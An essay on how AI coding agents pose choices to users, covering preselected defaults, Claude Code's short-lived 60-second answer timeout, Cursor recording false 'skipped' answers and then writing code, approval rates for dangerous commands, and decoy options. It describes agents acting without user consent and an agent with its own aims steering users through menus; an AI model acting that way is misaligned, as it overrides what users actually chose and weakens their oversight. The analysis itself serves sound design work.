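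The distinction between recommending an option and preselecting it matters because people in the experiment by Altmann and colleagues followed defaults more often than equally informative advice. A recommendation can also be worth following because the agent has just read the user's code, but starting the cursor on the recommended option gives the user no further reason to choose it.

Whether a question has a default can depend on the developer who displays it. In a sample program in Anthropic's guide, the options appear as a numbered list and the user has to type a number or an answer, which makes the question an active choice. Another developer could display the same question from Claude with the first option already selected, which would make that option the default.

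### Sixty seconds without an answer

Before version 2.1.198, released in the week of 29 June 2026, Claude Code waited indefinitely for users to answer its questions. That version introduced a time limit: if a question went unanswered for 60 seconds, Claude continued on its own judgment.

The change surprised some users. Timonweb's *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes a session in which Claude asked which approach to take, then picked one and started work while the user was still thinking. This happened three times before the user looked for the cause. The post is dated 9 July, several days after Anthropic reversed the change, so the user was presumably still running an older version.

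Anthropic restored waiting as the default in version 2.1.200, after the 60-second timeout had been the default for less than a week. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) dates that version to 3 July. Anthropic's release notes for the version and its *Week 27 · June 29* (2026) both describe the timeout as opt-in.

Thariq, the developer who built the question tool and made the change, explained it on the technology forum Hacker News. As models became more capable, people left them running for longer, and many reported that an unexpected question had blocked a long job. Feedback inside Anthropic on the timeout was good. Thariq apologised for the way the change went out and said it should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog.

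One person who replied to Thariq had several times left Claude on a job meant to last for hours, only to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. But others had come to rely on the question as a check on the agent. One called it a last defence against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions. Thariq had not designed the tool as a safety gate but acknowledged that some people now used it as one.

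Users who want a timeout can now set it to 60 seconds, 5 minutes or 10 minutes. A countdown appears for the last 20 seconds, and pressing any key restarts the timer. When the timer expires, Claude Code sends Claude any options the user has already selected, with a note that the user may be away. Claude then uses its own judgment and can ask again later. The timeout applies only to multiple-choice questions. Requests for permission and plans awaiting approval stay open until the user responds.

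Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) points out that the timeout does not submit the option labelled "Recommended". If the user does nothing, the decision passes to Claude, so no option on the list is the default in the strict sense. Claude will often pick the option it recommended, which has the same result as if that option had been the default, but it could also pick a plan that was never on the list.

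A timeout also removes a safeguard. Normally, if a user doesn't answer a coding agent's question, the job stays paused, which is annoying but easy to notice. With a timeout, the agent finishes the job without an answer, and the user may not have wanted the result.

These accounts come from people who were annoyed enough to write about the timeout. Anthropic has not published how many questions timed out, or how often users would have chosen something different. The accounts show that some users object strongly to an agent treating silence as permission to continue, but not how much the timeout changed the results they got.

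### Timers in Codex

Codex can also put a time limit on a question, after which the program displaying the question may resolve it, according to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a guide published under a pen name by a company that sells tools for agents. The guide describes a case in which Codex, while planning a task, asks a question with a 60-second countdown and then selects an answer itself. The guide does not specify which answer Codex selects. If it is always the recommended one, that option is a default in the full sense, because it takes effect when the user does not respond.

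In Claude Code, the user decides whether questions have a time limit. In Codex, the model that writes the options can also attach a time limit, so it has some control over what happens if the user does nothing. Rao's original format from January had no field for a time limit.

A commenter on Hacker News wrote that OpenAI was refusing to let users disable the timer. Mercer shows only that a request for a setting to turn it off was still open on 31 July 2026. By then, users had two workarounds. They could tell Codex in its standing instructions not to set time limits, which worked for only some people, or install a small script that removed the limit from each question before it reached the screen.

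### Answers that nobody gave

Some agents have recorded answers that no user gave. A bug report about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is titled *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. It describes questions that were reported to the agent as "skipped" after 44 seconds to three hours, although nobody had skipped them. In one overnight session, this happened to four questions at once while they were still on the screen. The agent received the same text as for a real skip, so it acted as if the user had agreed to move on. A reply to another report, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, called the problem a known issue and advised answering before the timeout.

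Claude Code has had similar faults. OrchestKit's *ask fallback* describes an intermittent bug in which a task stopped because Claude Code reported that the user had declined to answer. Several people who replied to Thariq complained that clicking the terminal window to bring it to the front selected an option.

Anyone studying defaults from such records has to remove these cases first. An accidental click or a false skip looks like a decision, and if accidental clicks tend to land on a particular option, they would inflate its share.

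### How often users approve

Many of an agent's questions offer only one proposal. The agent wants to run a command, or has written a plan, and the user can approve or refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports how often people refuse:

| What people were asked to approve | Refused |
|---|---|
| Single actions, in ordinary use | 3% |
| Plans, in ordinary use | 39% |
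| A clearly dangerous command, shown to paid testers | 13.6% |
| The same, early in a session | about 17% |
| The same, after 50 or more earlier requests | about 5% |

An approval rate of 97% cannot by itself show whether users read requests before approving them, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic suggests that many users approve without reading, but the rate would also be 97% if 3% of requests deserved refusal and users refused exactly those. If only 1% deserved refusal, a user who checked every command would approve 99% of them, just one percentage point fewer than a user who checked nothing.

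The results from the paid testers are much better evidence of inattention, because the right answer is known. Each of 1,053 testers worked on a coding task during which the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 refused it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful.

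The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people stop reading after dozens of harmless requests. The testers who reached 50 requests before the dangerous one may also have been those who approved quickly, which could explain part of the fall. Random timing of the dangerous request would rule this out, but Anthropic does not say whether the timing was random.

The difference in refusal rates between plans and single actions is also hard to interpret. A plan covers a whole piece of work, so it gives users more to object to. Refusing a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes before the agent writes any code. Many people who see a plan asked for one because they wanted to check the approach. A user may also get a hundred requests to run commands in a day but only a few plans. Any of these differences could raise the refusal rate for plans, even if people read both kinds of request equally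 carefully.

### Why this is not a default effect

In Claude Code, a request for permission stays open until someone answers it, so if the user does nothing, the command does not run. In that sense the default is closer to "no", and users approve by acting against it. The 97% figure is therefore not the share of people who keep a default of "yes".

The preselected answer may have the opposite effect. If the cursor starts on "yes", pressing enter approves the command, and a tired user will probably approve more, whereas pressing enter refuses the command if the cursor starts on "no". In another sample program in Anthropic's guide, anything other than the letter "y" counts as a refusal, so pressing enter alone blocks the command. The published figures show how often people approved under the design they had, but they don't compare designs like these, and the rate might have been much the same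 under another.

Measuring the default effect would require an experiment that assigns the preselected answer at random and keeps everything else the same, including the wording, the order and any "(Recommended)" label. For storage plans, the experiment would compare how many users choose Fast when Fast is preselected, when Cheap is preselected, and when nothing is.

To separate the effect of a default from that of advice, the experiment would also vary the "recommended" label independently of the preselected option, so some users would see Fast recommended but Cheap preselected. For requests to run commands, the experiment would randomise whether "approve" or "refuse" is preselected. It would count harmless and dangerous commands separately, because a default of "refuse" that stopped more dangerous commands might also stop many useful ones.

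The samples needed are small for a popular product. If users otherwise split about evenly, roughly 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect, and roughly 1,600 in each would give the same chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Each answer has to come from a different person, because 1,600 answers from a handful of heavy users would mostly reflect those users' habits.

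## How an AI system could choose which options and which preselected answer to offer

An AI system that asks its principal to choose has to decide what to list and what, if anything, to preselect. The list deserves more care than the preselection, because omitting a good option can do more harm than adding a decoy. A default helps most when the system knows more than the principal and a mistake is easy to undo. Telling people about a default is honest but does little to weaken its effect. Most of the relevant experiments used shoppers, employees or survey respondents, so applying them to an AI agent involves some guesswork.

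Suppose the storage provider sells six plans. The coding agent has measured the application's peak traffic at 3,500 reads a second, and the user has mentioned a launch next month that might double it.

| Plan | Reads per second | Price per month | What the agent can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1,000 | $10 | too slow for today's traffic |
| Cheap | 4,000 | $30 | enough for today |
| Balanced | 7,000 | $45 | just enough if traffic doubles |
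| Fast | 9,000 | $80 | leaves some room after that |
| Legacy | 8,000 | $90 | slower and more expensive than Fast |
| Premium | 14,000 | $130 | enough if traffic quadruples |

### Which plans to list

The agent could list all six plans, but that is more than Claude can offer in a single question, and Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises offering at most four or perhaps five answers in most circumstances. The agent could instead list only its favourite and one alternative, which is quick to read but leaves most of the decision to the agent.

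A better rule is for the agent to list each plan that would be best for this user in some plausible scenario, given what the agent doesn't know. Here it doesn't know whether traffic will double or how much spare capacity the user wants. Depending on the answers, Cheap, Balanced or Fast could be best, but Basic never is, so the agent would leave it out.

Whether to list Premium is less clear. Adding an expensive option can push people towards the middle one, as it did in Simonson and Tversky's camera experiment. But 21% of the people in that experiment chose the expensive camera, so removing it would have denied them their favourite. Whether to include an extreme option should therefore depend on whether this user might want it. Nothing the user has said suggests traffic above 9,000 reads, so a line under the list is enough: "Premium handles 14,000 reads for $130, if you expect to grow that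 much."

Balanced is now the middle option, and some users may choose it for that reason. Any list of three plans ordered by speed has a middle, and dropping Fast to avoid this would do more harm than the compromise effect. The agent can reduce the effect by stating what each plan covers. A user who reads that Balanced is just enough for double today's traffic has less reason to rely on its position in the list.

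Sometimes the agent should ask about the user's needs instead of asking which plan they want. The user knows more about the launch than the agent does but less about storage, so the agent could ask, "How much traffic do you expect after the launch?" The answer may settle which plan to buy. Because the agent then picks the plan itself, it should show the user its choice and let them change it.

### Plans that are worse than another plan

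Legacy is a decoy for Fast. The agent can drop it, keep it with a label, or leave the user to weed it out.

*Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* (Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, 2018) tested two of these remedies. In each experiment, about 200 people chose lottery tickets, shown as dots on a chart of prizes against chances of winning. Two tickets on each chart were worth considering, one with a bigger prize and the other with a better chance. The rest were worse, and most of them were decoys clustered near one of the two. The researchers measured how much more often people chose the ticket with the better chance when the decoys were near it than when they were near the other one.

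| Remedy | Effect of decoys on the usual chart | Effect with the remedy | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outline around the two good tickets | 11 points | 5 points | 6 points (−1 to 12) |
| Participants delete tickets until one is left | 8 points | 1.3 points | 7 points (2 to 11) |

Labelling the good options may have helped, but the evidence is weak. Having participants delete the decoys clearly helped, though the task took 14 minutes instead of six and a half. Deletion may have worked partly by slowing people down. In 65% of the trials, participants removed one of the two good tickets while decoys were still on the screen, so they were often not choosing between the two good tickets alone.

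An agent can delete Legacy itself, which takes none of the user's time. But software may not have all of the user's criteria, as Dimara and colleagues also point out. If Legacy is the only plan with servers in a country where the user's data must stay, it isn't dominated. The agent should drop a plan only after checking it on everything the user is known to care about, not just on speed and price.

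A plan that really is dominated can still be worth mentioning. The user may already be on Legacy, or a colleague may have recommended it, and if it were missing, the user might assume the agent overlooked it. Inferior options can also show what the market usually charges. In these cases the agent can add a sentence under the list saying that Legacy is slower than Fast and costs $10 more.

Such a sentence may do some harm. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which a dominated option that people could see but not choose still helped the option that dominated it. Reading about Legacy could likewise make a user think better of Fast. That is a reason to leave Legacy out when the user has no interest in it, but a small drawback when the user would otherwise wonder where it went.

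*Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes another remedy, adding a second decoy that helps the competitor and so offsets the first. This reduced the decoy effect in an earlier user study. In the storage example, the agent would add a plan with 3,000 reads at $40 to help Cheap. The user would then have to read two plans that nobody should buy, and the agent would have to guess how strong each decoy was. Adding a second decoy makes sense only where the agent can't remove Legacy, for instance on a page that someone else controls. Jeong and colleagues also found that bar charts reduced the decoy effect in their own experiment, which used three-option menus for products such as magazine subscriptions and phone plans. An agent could use such charts when it has to show the provider's full list.

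### "None of these" and the user's own proposal

No list covers everything, so the menu needs a way out. After the 2008 presidential election, pollsters asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote. Some people heard five issues and could name another, while the rest answered in their own words. Pew Research Center reports these results:

| | Five issues offered | Open question |
|---|---|---|
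| Named the economy | 58% | 35% |
| Named an issue that was not among the five | 8% | 43% |

Roughly a third of voters apparently chose a listed answer when they would otherwise have named something else. Some may have found that a listed issue covered what they meant, and others may have remembered the economy only when they heard it. Still, a free-text box does not make up for a missing option, and an agent can't conclude that its lists are complete just because users rarely type their own answers.

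Pollsters often ask an open question in a pilot study, then build the list of options from the most common answers. An agent can similarly ask a user who knows the subject, "What do you need from the storage?" before showing any plans. A user who has never bought storage would usually struggle to answer an open question and would learn more from a list.

A menu should let the user either reject every option ("none of these") or propose another ("something else"). Rejecting them all protects the user from a bad menu but leaves the agent to propose the next one. A counterproposal, if it takes little effort to make, removes most of the power that a take-it-or-leave-it offer gives the agent.

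*Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that merely offering a no-choice option may change which of the other options people prefer, even if nobody picks it. A developer who adds "none of these" to an existing question should therefore not assume that the other options' shares will stay in the same proportion to each other. Offering a way out is still better than forcing a user to buy a plan they may not want.

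### Which answer to preselect

An AI system could preselect its best guess, the option that is easiest to reverse, the option that changes nothing, or no option. The best choice depends mainly on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

Consider a user who would accept whatever the agent marks. Let *q* be the chance that the marked plan is right for this user, and *r* the chance that the same user would pick the right plan if required to choose. Comparing the plans takes effort *c*, and ending up with the wrong plan costs *L*. The default is better for this user than an active choice if:

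(1 − q)L < c + (1 − r)L, which is the same as q > r − c ÷ L

Suppose avoiding the effort of choosing is worth $5 to the user, a mistake costs $50, and the user would choose correctly 95% of the time. The agent should then preselect its guess if it is more than 85% likely to be right. If a mistake costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 94.9%, so the agent has to be about as reliable as the user. If the user would rush and be right only 70% of the time, requiring them to choose is a weaker safeguard, and the threshold for a $50 mistake falls to 60%.

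The agent also needs an accurate estimate of *q*, and its stated confidence may depend on which plans it compared. When Rajput and colleagues added one label to the list given to a commercial decision service, its top choice changed for 5% to 6% of texts in one large set, and for 15% if the new label paraphrased an existing one. On difficult texts, the top choice changed for 14% to 16%, and for 31% if the new label was a paraphrase. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the service's answers varied between identical runs. An agent can check for this instability by comparing the plans several times, in different orders and with one plan removed. If its top choice keeps changing, it should not mark one.

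Mistakes in different directions can also have very different costs. Suppose Fast comes with a one-year contract, so a user who only needed Cheap would waste $600. A user who needed Fast but got Cheap would lose about $50 to slow service before upgrading. Leaving Balanced aside, marking Fast is better only if:

(chance that Cheap is right) × $600 < (chance that Fast is right) × $50

The agent would have to be more than 92% sure of Fast before preselecting it. At 80%, Cheap is the better default, even though Fast is the agent's best guess.

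This argument holds only if someone notices the mistake and upgrades. There is good reason to doubt that this will happen, since many people in the payroll records and the Afghan savings experiment kept defaults they could easily have changed. An option is reversible in practice only if there is an occasion to reverse it, so an agent that marks Cheap should offer to check the traffic after the launch.

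"No change" is the natural default for deleting files or spending money, because an unwanted action can be much harder to undo than a delay. But it is not neutral, since choosing to keep a server that is about to run out of space, for example, means letting the application fail.

Requiring an answer can also get people to make decisions they would otherwise put off. Josephs, Bayard and colleagues (2018), in *Active Choice Intervention Increases Advance Directive Completion*, randomly assigned 642 new employees to an active choice and 637 to usual care. The active choice led more people to complete an advance directive, a document that states which medical treatments a person would want if they were too ill to say.

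| Preselected answer | Agent's guess is good | Agent's guess is poor | Agent's aims differ from the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | saves effort, and most users get the right plan | users who don't check get the wrong plan | those users get the plan the agent prefers |
| Most reversible | some users have to upgrade later | mistakes are cheap if somebody looks again | limits the damage, if the agent doesn't decide what counts as reversible |
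| No change | delays a useful decision | avoids a bad action but keeps existing problems | inattention gains the agent nothing, but a bad status quo still helps it |
| None | costs every user some effort | users rely on their own judgment | removes the mark but not any omissions |

The last column is the hardest to handle, because the user usually can't tell whether it applies. Even users who do know may discount the default too little, as many choosers did in the card experiment by Altmann and colleagues. A rule that lets the agent mark its best guess whenever its aims are sound doesn't protect the user if the agent also judges its own aims. The developer or the user has to set the rule in advance, in terms that someone else can check, such as "Never preselect an option that costs more than $50 to undo."

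Even then, an agent with its own aims can leave Balanced off the list or describe it badly. Barring the agent from preselecting an option addresses the smaller part of the problem. An independent source of alternatives, such as the provider's own price page, would help more.

*Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists six features on which to judge a default, including how visible the decision is, how far the default is customised, and whether the menu-setter discloses its intent. An AI agent could customise defaults more than an employer, which usually has to choose one savings rate for everyone. But customisation also makes the agent's mistakes harder to spot, because different users can see different defaults.

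For the storage question, the agent could reasonably mark no option and ask about the launch. If the user has already said that traffic will double, the agent can mark Balanced and give the reason.

### When nobody answers

Whatever the agent does when the user doesn't reply is also a default, even if no option on the screen is marked. Pressing enter at least shows that the user is there and has seen the question, whereas a user who doesn't reply may just be away. The agent can therefore preselect Balanced, so that pressing enter chooses it, but not buy it if the user never replies.

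Waiting indefinitely for an answer is the safest rule, but a question asked at midnight can hold up work until morning. Continuing on the agent's own judgment avoids the delay, but when Claude Code did this for a short period, after 60 seconds without an answer, some users objected strongly. A middle option is to continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer and, if none is left, take the most reversible step. For example, the agent could build the rest of the application and test it on a free local database until the user picks a plan.

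If the agent plans to proceed without an answer, it should state the deadline and the consequence when it asks the question: "If I don't hear from you by 9:00, I'll start with Cheap, which you can upgrade without moving any data." The log should then show that the agent chose Cheap, because recording it as the user's answer would mislead anyone who later reads the log, including the agent.

An agent should ideally ask at the start of a long job, before the user leaves, what to do if a question comes up while they are away. The user should have to choose an answer, because a preselected "use your judgment" would let them authorise every later decision with one careless keystroke.

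### Whether disclosure weakens a default

If people resisted a default once they knew about it, an agent could preselect its preferred option and warn them that it had done so. The philosopher Luc Bovens expected something like this resistance, writing that such techniques "typically work best in the dark". Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested the idea with alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*.

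Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive. For five treatments, such as a feeding tube, the form already had an answer ticked, favouring either comfort or a longer life. Some people learned about the defaults before they started and others only after they had finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. These are the average shares choosing comfort:

| | Comfort ticked on first form | Longer life ticked on first form | Default effect |
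|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not told beforehand | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |
| Second form, told before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8 points |

The warning may have weakened the default's effect but did not remove it. The percentages imply groups of only about 100 to 130 people, so the difference between 17 and 10 points could easily be due to chance. The warning also told people that others had received the opposite default. A default assigned that way is not much of a recommendation, so any real fall may have happened because people no longer took the default as advice, not because they knew it could influence them.

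On the second form, people knew about the defaults and had to answer afresh, but the answers preselected earlier still influenced them. This is the more worrying result for anyone who hopes to undo a default by asking again. However, the default had no effect on people's overall goal for care. At least three quarters chose comfort whichever answer was preselected, presumably because they already knew what they wanted.

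In most later tests, disclosure left the effect intact. Of the experiments with real stakes reviewed in *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), only one found that disclosure weakened a default. In that experiment, the share of people giving some of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications, most of them about defaults, and found that disclosure slightly strengthened the effect on behaviour, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). That increase disappeared when the analysis used only studies with a group that received no nudge. Some of the disclosure messages also asked people to help the researchers, so they did not test disclosure alone.

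Disclosure could strengthen a default's effect for good reasons. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* suggests that disclosure turns an implied recommendation into an explicit one and can make the menu-setter seem honest. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, found that people complied more with digital defaults when the menu-setter volunteered a disclosure. This is welcome if the agent has good aims, but an agent with bad aims could use a frank-sounding notice as another way to win trust.

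The apparent strengthening of the default effect in a Belgian office is harder to interpret. In *Defaults at Work*, Celis, Dirix and colleagues (2025) raised adjustable desks to standing height every evening. The share of time that employees stood rose from 1.8% to 4.9% when they were given no explanation, and reached 11.3% in a later phase when they were given one. But the second increase could also have come from a sign on each desk in that phase asking people to leave it raised, or from the same employees having already been through the first phase.

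Disclosures may also seem to change so little because many people don't take them in. Michaelsen cites several studies in which about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without a disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it with one. So the experiments show fairly well that defaults still influence people who are given a typical disclosure, but not that they still influence people who fully understand them.

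The content of the notice probably matters, since choosers in the card experiment accepted fewer defaults when they knew of a conflict of interest. "The developer earns a commission on Fast" gives the user a reason to reject the default that "defaults can influence your choice" does not. An agent should state why it marked an option and who gains from it. It should do so before the user chooses, because in some of the studies Michaelsen reviewed, people thought worse of a menu-setter when they learned about a default afterwards.

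### Auditing a menu by random assignment

A developer can test the list of options, as well as the preselected answer, by randomly assigning users to different versions. Pollsters often compare two versions of a question this way, giving each to half the sample. The developer could show Legacy to only half the users, or add the omitted option, Balanced, for half of them and count how many choose it. If the plans have a natural order, such as by price, the developer can reverse it for half the users.

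The number of answers needed for each version is approximately:

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

*d* is the difference in shares that the audit should detect, and *p* is the average of the two shares. The 15.7 comes from the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real difference. For a shift from 50% to 55%, *p* is 0.525 and *d* is 0.05, which gives about 1,570.

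| Share choosing Fast, version 1 | Version 2 | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | about 39,000 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,570 |
| 50% | 60% | about 390 |
| 50% | 77% | about 50 |

The last row is a shift of 27 points, the average default effect that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no outcomes. An audit can therefore detect a typical default effect with very few users, but it would need tens of thousands to detect an effect as small as the one in the supermarket wine data. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it. A test with 390 answers per version would usually miss a 5-point shift, so a developer who finds nothing significant in such a test has not shown that the menu is harmless.

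A default that changes what users choose may still serve them well. If marking Fast as the default raises its share from 50% to 60%, the extra users may have learned something useful from the mark or may have stopped thinking. The developer would need to follow users who saw the mark and users who didn't, and compare how many in each group later changed plan, overpaid or ran out of capacity. If the group that saw the mark did no worse and spent less time deciding, the default was probably a good one.

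Comparing two versions of a menu doesn't work for a rare decision with high stakes. Suppose agents at one company ask 20 times a year whether to move a customer database to a new system. Detecting a 5-point shift would take 3,140 answers across the two versions, or 157 years. Even a 10-point shift would take 39 years, and both the agents and the databases would change in that time. One year's 20 answers, split between the versions, would reveal only an enormous effect.

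Pooling answers from many companies would provide a large enough sample but mix decisions with different stakes and right answers. Default effects vary so much between settings that the average might be of little use in predicting the effect in this one. The company also can't safely rely on the result of an audit of storage plans, because people have less reason to think hard about those. Random assignment means knowingly giving some principals a menu that the agent considers worse, which is acceptable for a $45 plan but hard to justify when a mistake could destroy customer records.

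For such questions, someone has to check the menu before the principal answers. A second person or a separate AI system can draw up a list of alternatives from the same material without seeing the first list, and the principal can then see any option that appears on only one list. Two systems with similar training may overlook the same option, so a person who knows the subject is the better check when one is available. The effort of making an active choice is also trivial compared with the harm a mistake could do here, so the agent should preselect nothing and wait for an answer.
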